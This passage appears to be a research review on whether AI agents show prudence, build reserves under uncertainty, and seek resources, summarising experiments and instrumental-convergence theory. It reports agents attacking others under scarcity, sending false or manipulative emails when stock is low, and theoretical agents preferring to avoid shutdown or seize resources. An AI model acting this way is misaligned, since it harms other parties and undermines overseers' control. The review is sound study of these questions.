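In more realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios, especially when its own autonomy or influence was at stake. Caution was most stable when a low outcome triggered a stated harm, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording these scenarios moved the normalised certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios without a stated harm. But this caution doesn't require a curved utility function, because the low outcome brings a harm that its number doesn't include, as with a budget that must stay above zero.

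### The effects of training

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that this alignment training can make a model more risk-averse. They first measured the risk aversion of 50 models with five tasks, including one in which the model could invest part of $10 in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Models with higher ethics or safety ratings tended to be more cautious.

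They then gave five models extra alignment training and tested them again. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%, and the models stayed more cautious even when told to seek risk. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between models. Alignment training can therefore increase caution, but it may not be the main influence on it. The five models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, yet later GPT models moved towards risk neutrality even though OpenAI also trains them to be helpful and harmless.

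Training in mathematical reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. For conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5, and answers changed more with the order of the options, their framing as gains or losses, and requests for an explanation. Among open models, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to maximising the average payoff.

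By contrast, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in its tests of preferences. The direction of change may depend on the task, so a drift towards risk neutrality in simple gambles might not appear in other choices.

A model's general level of caution may still carry over between tasks. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and allocate investments. They measured how cautiously each model acted at a given level of danger, as judged by the model itself. Five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included,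 the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the other two rankings (p = 0.47). Six models are too few to tell whether Grok 4 is an outlier or the pattern is unreliable.

### Why risk aversion doesn't reveal prudence

A certainty equivalent for a 50/50 gamble compares the utility of three payoffs: the gamble's two outcomes and the sure amount. Three points can show that the utility curve bends, but it takes at least four to show how the bend changes, which the third derivative measures.

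GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens is consistent with all three utility functions below. The last two columns give the certainty equivalents of two lotteries. Each starts with an even chance of 15 or 10 and adds a risk of plus or minus 5, to the 15 in one lottery and to the 10 in the other. Both lotteries have a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 18.75.

| Utility of x tokens | Third derivative | 50% chance of 20 | Risk on the 15: 10 (75%) or 20 (25%) | Risk on the 10: 15 (75%) or 5 (25%) |
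|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−0.0506x) | Positive | 7.57 | 12.07 | 11.99 |
| x − 0.0170x² | Zero | 7.57 | 11.95 | 11.95 |
| x − 0.00068x³ | Negative | 7.57 | 11.72 | 11.90 |

The first agent is prudent, but its two values differ by only 0.08 tokens, far less than the random variation in Opus 5's certainty equivalent. Comparing separate estimates would therefore be a poor way to detect prudence. Having the model choose directly between the two lotteries would be better.

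The third derivative of a utility function can be estimated from several certainty equivalents at different payoffs, as Schneider and Sutter did for their pupils. By this reasoning, the dollar results would imply prudence over some range of payoffs if one expected-utility function explained all of Opus 5's choices. Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid an even chance of $5 or $15. A quadratic utility function that fit this choice would peak at about $35, and an agent with that function would have no use for a larger prize. Opus 5 still distinguished between prizes of millions of dollars.

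But Opus 5's certainty equivalents change with the presentation and the beneficiary, so it is doubtful that a single function of the payoff explains its choices. It might have learned to be more careful with larger sums. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six open models. The best fit correctly predicted between 60% and 94% of new choices, depending on the model, where guessing would get about half right. The best-fitting kind of function differed between models, and the best-fitting functions were often not concave.

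Even when an agent maximises expected utility, its utility function can be hard to recover from its choices. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) ran simulations and found that utility estimates were imprecise when based on a realistic number of choices under uncertainty. Replacing some of those choices with choices at known odds narrowed the range of the estimates by less than 1%.

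Two other studies measured risk aversion in language models, but their results aren't evidence about prudence because the utility functions they used determine in advance whether a risk-averse agent is prudent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all 12 models tested were risk-averse. It fitted quadratic utility, which has zero prudence, and described each portfolio only by its average return and standard deviation, so the models couldn't see differences in skewness. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found two OpenAI models more risk-averse than people, but it used CRRA utility, which makes every risk-averse agent prudent.

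More complicated gambles don't always isolate prudence. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. The choices revealed a more detailed pattern of preferences than the certainty equivalents the model reported. But with three fixed payoffs, a gamble's mean and variance determine all its probabilities. Two different gambles therefore can't have the same mean and variance, so no number of these choices could isolate prudence.

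### A direct test

A direct test could start with the lottery pair that defines prudence. Both lotteries offer an even chance of 100 or 50 credits, but one adds a risk of plus or minus 30 to the 100 and the other adds it to the 50. The average payoff is the same, so a model that only calculates averages has no basis for choosing between them.

When a model has no reason to prefer either option, though, its answer may depend on their order. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model scored 0 if it always chose the same label and 1 if it chose each equally often. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. In a prudence test, this bias could make an indifferent model look consistently prudent or imprudent. The experimenter should therefore present every pair in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did with their other menus, and count a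 preference only if the model chooses the same option both times.

The next step is to measure the strength of the preference. The experimenter can subtract a small amount from every payoff in the prudent arrangement, which has the risk on the 100, and increase that amount until the model switches. The logarithmic agent would give up 5.4 credits before switching. The quadratic agent and a model that maximises its average payoff might happen to choose the prudent arrangement when nothing was subtracted, but both would switch as soon as anything was.

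Some simple rules could also produce prudent answers. For example, a model that compares only the worst payoffs will always appear prudent, because the worst payoff is 50 when the risk is on the 100 and 20 when it is on the 50. One test for this rule is to give both arrangements the same extra 20% chance of paying only 10, which makes their worst payoffs equal. An expected-utility agent's preference between the free arrangements should not change, because the shared outcome cancels out. A model that stops choosing the prudent arrangement after this change was probably following the worst-case rule.

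The test should then vary several features separately:

- **Starting wealth and stakes.** Lau and Yoo (2022) found that the strength of people's prudence varied over the range of incomes in their experiment, and that simply counting prudent choices can hide a mixture of attitudes. Multiplying every payoff by ten should multiply the price by ten for a CRRA agent without other wealth.
- **Wording.** Rewritten questions with unusual numbers would make it harder for a model to repeat an answer from its training data. The experimenter should also compare answers with and without an explanation.
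- **Source of the odds.** Ge and colleagues found that models chose differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities.
- **Beneficiary and resource.** The model could choose for itself, its user or another AI system, and the payoffs could be money, GPU cores or calls to an outside service.

None of the outcomes should trigger a further harm, and the model should know that a low balance won't lead to its shutdown.

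Researchers need to count refusals separately. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so often. In a scenario about its own autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Discarding refusals could therefore bias the results even if the experimenter balanced the order of the options.

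Repeating the same question also adds little information when a model is nearly deterministic. Fifty identical answers are closer to one observation than to fifty, so the number of different lottery pairs matters more than the number of repetitions.

### Do models act on the preferences they state?

A model could pass this test and still manage its own budget differently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report a gap of this kind in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of new choices on average.

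The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They were told that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing these promises, and preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were asked directly to try harder, their entries won 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of improving their work.

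This shows that a model can choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers. The gap between choices and behaviour could be smaller for saving, because the model has to divide a budget rather than try harder. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices of action under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences the models state. But even inferred preferences may not carry over to a different kind of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in preference tests with their play in strategic games. The tests suggested more concern for others and the environment than the games, in which the models favoured their own payoffs more than the tests predicted.

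A saving task with real consequences would show whether prudence carries over to such choices. The task could follow the design of *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which required 20 language models to perform the tasks they chose. It could also draw on Hao and Xie (2025), who gave five language models problems about dividing consumption between two periods, some with a stated utility function and some without.

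Suppose a model receives 120 credits for one session of work and expects about 100 more for a second. At the start of each session it decides how many credits to spend, and any it keeps in the first carry over to the second. In one version the second payment is exactly 100. In the others it is 100 plus or minus 30, or 100 plus or minus 60. Precautionary saving is the extra amount the model keeps when the second payment is risky. Because the first payment is larger, most models have a reason to save something even without risk, so an imprudent model has room to save less when risk is added.

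The scoring rule can make a risk-neutral model look prudent. If each credit buys one attempt with a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance of success with c credits is 1 − 0.98^c, which is almost exactly CARA utility with α = 0.02. A model that only maximises the number of problems solved should therefore save more when its second payment is risky. The experimenter can separate the rule's effect from the model's own attitude by stating the rule and comparing the model's behaviour with the predictions below. The lottery column shows the most a model should give up to have the ±30 risk added to the 100 instead of the 50, if it will spend the resulting credits in one session under the same rule.

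| Score for spending c credits | Price in the lottery task | Extra saving, ±30 | Extra saving, ±60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | None | None |
| c − c²/400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − exp(−0.02c) | 3.9 | 4.3 | 14.8 |
| ln c | 5.4 | 3.9 | 14.5 |

The quadratic rule in the second row is the most useful for detecting prudence that comes from the model itself. It gives the model a reason to spread its spending evenly but no reason to save more against risk. If the model still pays for the prudent arrangement and also saves more as the spread grows, its choices and actions are consistent. Letting the model inspect the random draws would help rule out distrust of the odds as an explanation.

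If the model pays for the prudent arrangement but saves nothing extra, its choices between gambles don't reliably predict how it will manage a budget. A test based only on gambles would miss the caution of a model that saves more but won't pay for the arrangement.

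## Do AI agents build reserves when their future is uncertain?

Some AI agents build reserves, but none of the studies below shows that uncertainty is the reason. Showing this would require a test that makes an agent's future income more uncertain while keeping its average the same. These studies changed the average too, changed something else, or kept the risk constant.

The evidence covers reinforcement learners and language models. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward that its designer chooses. If that reward is a prudent utility function, theory gives the right amount of saving, and the only question is whether the agent learns to save that much. A language model's utility function is unknown, so researchers can only infer from its behaviour whether it has a precautionary motive.

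### Learning to save by trial and error

Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated learning agents with logarithmic utility. Each quarter, an agent receives $9,042 if it is employed and about 47% of that if it is unemployed. An employed agent has a 6% chance of being unemployed the next quarter, and an unemployed agent has a 39% chance of finding work. Agents cannot borrow. A neural network estimates how much future utility each level of savings will bring. After each quarter, the agent compares this estimate with the outcome and adjusts the network.

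Kaplowitz first trains the network to copy the exact solution, so the simulation tests whether an agent can keep a good saving policy while it learns from its own experience, not whether it can find one from scratch. In one run, the policy had drifted from the exact solution by quarter 10, and most of the systematic error didn't disappear until quarter 240, after 60 simulated years. After 50 quarters, the learners were generally spending more than they would have under the exact solution.

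Among the learning agents, those with more past unemployment spent less. Losing a job is a bad surprise, so the agent lowers its estimate of how well it will do in the future. The network lowers this estimate most near the agent's current savings and less at higher savings levels, which makes extra savings look more valuable. An agent that had always been unemployed would spend about $340 a quarter less, or 3.8% of full pay, than one with the same assets and income that had never been unemployed.

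This extra saving is a learning error, even though it looks like precaution. The odds of unemployment never changed, and an agent that knew them would have ignored its history and looked only at its current assets and job. The extra saving may still partly offset the learners' general tendency to overspend.

Kaplowitz also solved the model exactly for an agent that overestimates the risk of unemployment. This agent multiplies the chances of losing a job and of staying unemployed by 1.5 (before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one), and it spends less at every level of assets. But it also expects a lower long-run income, about 88% of full pay rather than 93%, so part of its extra saving isn't precautionary. It spends a smaller share of a windfall, whereas learners that have been unemployed more tend to spend a larger share. This difference could help an observer tell an agent that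 overestimates the risk from one that has merely had bad luck.

An earlier paper, *Learning from zero* (Shi, 2022), studies a harder version of the problem. The agent starts with random neural networks and doesn't know its own utility function, which is again logarithmic. Each period it consumes part of its output and invests the rest, and it explores by adding some random variation to these choices to discover better ones. After a permanent change in the economy, an agent that explored very little consumed almost everything, one that explored a lot invested nearly everything, and one that explored a moderate amount fell in between.

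The optimal policy was to invest about 40% of output both before and after the change. All the risk in Shi's model falls on what the investment produces, so even a perfect learner with logarithmic utility would have shown no precautionary response. The change also raised typical productivity by about 26%, so it altered more than risk.

In Kuriksha (2021), *An Economy of Neural Networks*, learners face income risk and look back at recent choices, adjusting towards what would have given them higher utility. Some still get stuck saving nothing, and others save far too much. In the main version of the model, these mistakes reduce their welfare about as much as losing a tenth of consumption would. Kuriksha shows that the method can find a very good policy, but only with favourable settings and sufficiently varied experiences.

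### Why rare losses are hard to learn from

Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility earns 100 today. Tomorrow it has a 1% chance of earning only 10 and a 99% chance of earning 100.9, so its average income is still 100. If it knows these odds, it should save about 3.

Now suppose the agent has to estimate the odds from 100 past periods. There is a 37% chance that the bad outcome never occurred in those periods, so the agent saves nothing. There is also a 37% chance that it occurred exactly once, so the agent saves the right amount, and a 26% chance that it occurred at least twice, so the agent saves 5.2 or more. Even after 1,000 periods, the agent's estimate of the probability would typically be off by almost a third.

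A learner that makes a small adjustment after every period has a related problem. At the right level of saving, each ordinary period pushes it slightly towards saving less and each bad period pushes it 99 times as hard towards saving more, so its reserve tends to shrink for a long time and then jump. Smaller adjustments would reduce the jumps but slow learning.

The agent also has to learn what a reserve is worth. If it has no savings when the bad outcome arrives, it learns that the outcome is terrible, but not how much better it would have done with 3 units saved. It must either experiment with saving beforehand or work out what would have happened, as Kuriksha's agents do. Experimenting takes time, and Kuriksha notes that agents in an earlier version of Shi's paper needed hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

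Such numbers matter less if the agent can practise in a simulator. In *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hill, Bardoscia and Turrell (2021) trained an agent until its consumption was within about 1% of the correct path, which took roughly 4,000 simulated experiences and two minutes on a laptop. They call the task precautionary saving, but the agent faces no uncertainty because it knows in advance when its wage will halve. The method also had more help than most learners get, because it used the model's equations to calculate the best action at each step.

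A developer who knows the risks could therefore train an agent, before release, to hold a sensible reserve, but an agent that has to discover a rare risk after release could go a long time without a reserve.

### Financial advice from a language model

Language models can learn about reserves from text without ever running out of money. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers replaced details such as age, income and savings with those of simulated people, then sent the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The simulated people followed its advice every year from age 22.

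The advice led to large reserves. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. GPT-5.2 mentioned ready cash, usually as an emergency fund, in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had brought it up.

Choukhmane and colleagues then looked for the CRRA preferences that would best explain the advice:

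| Model and type of request | Weight on next year's utility | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' own words | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed request written by the researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' own words | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' own words | 1.032 | 5.3 |

A weight of 1.034 means caring 3.4% more about next year's utility than about this year's, which is very unusual. A risk aversion of 5.3 already implies a strong precautionary motive, but it couldn't explain all of the recommended saving, so the rest shows up in the fit as patience. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 might instead be aiming high because people tend to save less than they are told to. The fit can't show whether the advice is prudent, because every risk-averse agent with CRRA utility is prudent.

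GPT-5.2 was much worse at using a reserve than at building one. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut their spending by a similar percentage. In the economists' model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings until they find work. Giving GPT-5.2 complete information about each person's finances made almost no difference. The researchers' detailed request, which also told it to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning, made the fall in spending smaller and shorter.

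Rules of thumb probably explain some of this. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of assets, in line with a rule popular among financial advisers. A model could also repeat the rule "keep three to six months of expenses" without accounting for the risk the money is meant to cover.

When respondents chose to mention economic conditions in a request, usually worries about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of whether uncertainty raises recommended saving. The simulation assigned requests at random among people of similar age, income and employment, so differences in their finances are unlikely to explain the increase. But a recession also lowers expected income, which is a reason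 to save even without prudence.

### Running a company's finances

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 language models in charge of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million. Each month, the model can update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Requests for money can fail, and new money takes one to six months to arrive, so a model that waits until the cash is nearly gone could run out. If the balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

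Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the models' runs lasted all 132 months, although the survival rates they list for individual models average 19%. Both human finance experts survived. The table compares the experts with five of the models.

| Decision-maker | Runs that survived | Months spent seeking funds | Months spent doing nothing | Average peak cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 3.4% | 2.3% | $181 million |
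| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 13.5% | 58.4% | $100 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 7.2% | 82.9% | $54 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 8.0% | 82.4% | $78 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 5.2% | 94.8% | $52 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.1% | $39 million |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. The experts had built up cash during the first 20 months. They asked for money less often than Qwen3.5-9B, but 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% of the model's, and they raised more than twice as much. They spent nearly all their other months updating the accounts.

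The weakest models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 explored in the first month, then did almost nothing until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never updated the accounts, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Good times may have made inaction look safe. Llama 3.3 70B never raised any money, yet its cash peaked at about $39 million before it went broke.

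The gap between models and experts may be smaller than it looks. Han and colleagues had two finance professionals check the simulator's full trajectories. Their years of experience (over 8 and over 14) match those of the two experts who played it. If they were the same people, they could have known that a downturn was coming. The models also date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

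Poor survival doesn't mean that the models are imprudent, either. A surviving company's score is five times its annual revenue plus its cash, minus a small charge for looking up information. This score is linear in money, but even a risk-neutral agent would want a reserve to avoid bankruptcy. The models that ran out of cash therefore failed to plan for survival, whatever their attitude to risk. Han and colleagues also used the same amount of random noise in every run, so their results can't show whether any model would hold more cash in a less predictable economy.

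### Gathering food and running short of stock

Unlike the company simulation, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gave its language models no explicit goal. It placed them on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that live off scattered food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each piece of food, and dies if it runs out of energy. It can also share energy, attack others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce.

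Once they had plenty, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in food-rich areas, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Moving uses twice as much energy as staying still, so the exploring doesn't show that GPT-4o agents were trying to build larger reserves. The population had also reached its limit of 60, so the agents couldn't use extra energy to reproduce. One agent in the study had 343 units, enough to stay still for more than 300 turns, and would have gained little from more food.

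A separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows reserves more clearly. Most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had the necessary 150 units, which left them with very little, but a substantial minority first built up much more. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a range of strategies, from immediate reproduction to conservative accumulation. They didn't vary how predictable the food supply was, so the agents that built up more might have been protecting themselves against bad luck, or they might simply have been slow to reproduce.

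Extreme scarcity made some agents aggressive. When two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials. This fell to 17% when the instructions also told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game. The percentages suggest about six trials per condition. With no food available, a shortage was certain, so the agents needed more energy immediately rather than a reserve for later.

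Shortage also seems to affect how agents treat their business partners. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each email contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat, and factual claims were checked separately against the simulator's records. About 13% of the emails contained at least one of these, and most of those contained false claims.

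Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for that run had 1.58 times the odds of sending such an email. If an email would otherwise have a 12% chance of being misleading or harmful, this would raise it to about 18%. The result weakens when other models do the judging:

| Emails counted | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
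| Flagged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Flagged by all three | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |
| Flagged by Claude and at least one other | 1.61 | 1.08 to 2.40 |

The link is plausible but not robust. It holds in comparisons of the same agent at different times and under a majority vote of the judges. But it nearly vanishes for the emails that all three judges flagged, and Li and colleagues found no clear link with falling revenue. They also couldn't tell whether agents misled others to get supplies or just checked their facts less carefully when they were busy. Low stock measures how little an agent has now, whereas an agent with a precautionary motive would order more stock when its future sales became harder to predict.

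### Changing only the uncertainty

None of these studies raises uncertainty while holding average income fixed. Most could do so with a small change to the design.

| Study | What differed | Was average income held fixed? | A change that would test for precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplowitz | Beliefs about unemployment | No, it fell | Cut unemployment pay from 47% to 27% of full pay, and raise full pay by 3% |
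| Shi | How productivity evolves | No, it rose | Add a risky income that doesn't depend on investment |
| Hill and colleagues | Wage before and after a known date | No, and nothing was uncertain | Make the size of the wage cut uncertain, with the same average |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Topics in the requests | Not controlled | State next year's income as either certain or risky |
| Han and colleagues | The decision-maker | Yes, but so was the risk | Increase the monthly noise |
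| Masumori and Ikegami | The model and the amount of food | No | Make each piece of food worth 0 or 100 with equal chances |
| Li and colleagues | Stock levels, which the agents influenced | No | Make customer demand more variable |

The results would show whether the learners can find the reserve that theory prescribes. For language models, more saving alone wouldn't establish prudence, because running out carries a penalty in both the company and the grid. The experimenter would also have to make ruin impossible, or calculate how much a risk-neutral agent would hold and check whether the model holds more.

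The financial advice study would be the easiest to adapt. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests to see how GPT-5.2's advice changed. They could do the same with a sentence about next year's income, giving it as $60,000 in one version and as an even chance of $40,000 or $80,000 in the other. These should be after-tax amounts, since a progressive tax would otherwise make the risky income lower on average.

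When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the same request, the recommended annual spending typically had a standard deviation of $3,220. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 160 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference in recommended spending.

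## Would prudence strengthen an AI agent's drive to acquire resources?

Researchers have argued since 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI agent a reason to gather resources, because resources are useful. Their argument would hold even without uncertainty. Prudence matters for a narrower claim, that an agent facing more risk wants more resources than it otherwise would. Under simple assumptions, the extra amount equals the precautionary premium. It is often small, but some kinds of risk can make it very large or even infinite.

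### Why most goals favour gathering resources

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless their designers counteract them. One of these is to acquire resources. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot that cares only about winning chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It also has a reason to hurry, since resources acquired early are useful for longer and rivals can't take them first.

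Economists make a similar assumption about people. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes money as an instrumental subgoal of consumers who maximise expected utility. Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates.

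In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency for reinforcement learners. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. An agent that cares only about the final state therefore has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on.

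*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains what "most" means in the theorem. For any reward function, the theorem covers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one state's options include a copy of another's, at least as many reassignments give the first state more power than the second as give it less. The theorem counts all these reassignments equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random.

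Tarsney's version, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk to get it. More money, energy or compute might widen the range in this way, though Tarsney acknowledges that this idealises what resources can do.

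Often neither of two positions includes all the options of the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it can be sure to avoid that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

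### Being useful isn't the same as being worth the cost

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to gather resources.

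Gallow also assumes random goals, but lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find a bias towards actions that leave less to chance and, in multi-stage decisions, towards actions that leave more choices for later. But these actions don't necessarily gather resources.

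The two sets of results are compatible, because acquiring resources usually has downsides that the simplest models leave out. In the shutdown example, suppose each final state's utility is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If staying on lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, the chance that it prefers to stay on falls from 75% to 65%. If staying on lowers its utility by 0.25, the chance is about 50%, so the bias disappears.

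One reply is that these costs would be much lower for a very capable agent. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. This answer seems too strong when the cost is time. An agent that can gather resources in a second delays getting the milk less than one that needs a year, whatever else it wants.

Other agents also make gathering resources less attractive. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Tarsney thinks the case for power-seeking is strongest when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect agents to gather resources, but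 doesn't establish how much.

### How much does uncertainty add?

Suppose an agent can acquire resources by working for them, unlike the agents in the saving models. It starts with w and acquires a units, each of which costs a fixed amount of effort, c, measured in utility. It then faces a zero-mean background risk ε. The agent maximises

E[u(w + a + ε)] − ca,

so it stops when another unit would add as much expected utility as it costs:

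E[u'(w + a + ε)] = c.

Without the risk, it would stop at the amount a₀ where u'(w + a₀) = c. With the risk, the precautionary premium ψ allows us to replace the expected marginal utility with u'(w + a − ψ). The agent therefore stops when w + a − ψ = w + a₀, which gives

a = a₀ + ψ.

The agent acquires exactly ψ more. Under CARA utility, ψ doesn't depend on wealth, so the extra amount is the same however much the agent already has. For other utility functions, ψ is evaluated at the agent's new, higher level of resources.

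A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar that would stop working at $200 without risk works until it has $243.38 when it faces a risk of plus or minus $100. The additional $43.38 is twice the extra amount it would save in the two-period saving model, where each dollar saved leaves less to consume today and so makes the next dollar harder to give up. If the effort per dollar also rose by about 1% with each dollar acquired, the risk would lead the agent to acquire only $21.69 more than it would without risk.

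Risk can also make an agent start acquiring resources when it otherwise wouldn't. If this agent already had $220, it would do no work without the risk, but with the risk it would work to acquire another $23.38.

By contrast, an agent with linear utility has the strongest appetite for resources but no precautionary motive. If a unit is worth more than the effort of getting it, the agent takes every unit it can get, whether or not it faces the risk. A survival budget would change this, as it does for saving. We therefore can't infer whether an agent is prudent from seeing it gather resources.

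### Safe and risky ways to acquire

So far, each unit of effort has produced a guaranteed gain. If an agent instead has to gamble for resources, background risk can make it gamble less.

The table compares four agents. The columns on safe units assume, for each curved utility function, an effort cost at which the agent would stop at 100 units if there were no risk. The columns on gambling assume that the agent already has 100 units and can stake any number of units, with an even chance of losing the stake or gaining one and a half times the stake. At 100 units, the quadratic, CARA and logarithmic agents all have an absolute risk aversion of 0.01.

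| Agent | Extra safe units, risk of ±30 | Extra safe units, risk of ±60 | Stake, no background risk | Stake, risk of ±30 | Stake, risk of ±60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | None | All it can | All it can | All it can |
| Quadratic, b = 1/400 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 4.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Logarithmic | 8.3 | 28.1 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 |

The logarithmic agent responds to more background risk by working harder for safe units and gambling less. If it could do both at once, a risk of plus or minus 60 would lead it to acquire 28.5 extra safe units and stake 13.8. The extra units make it more willing to gamble, but not enough to offset the effect of the background risk.

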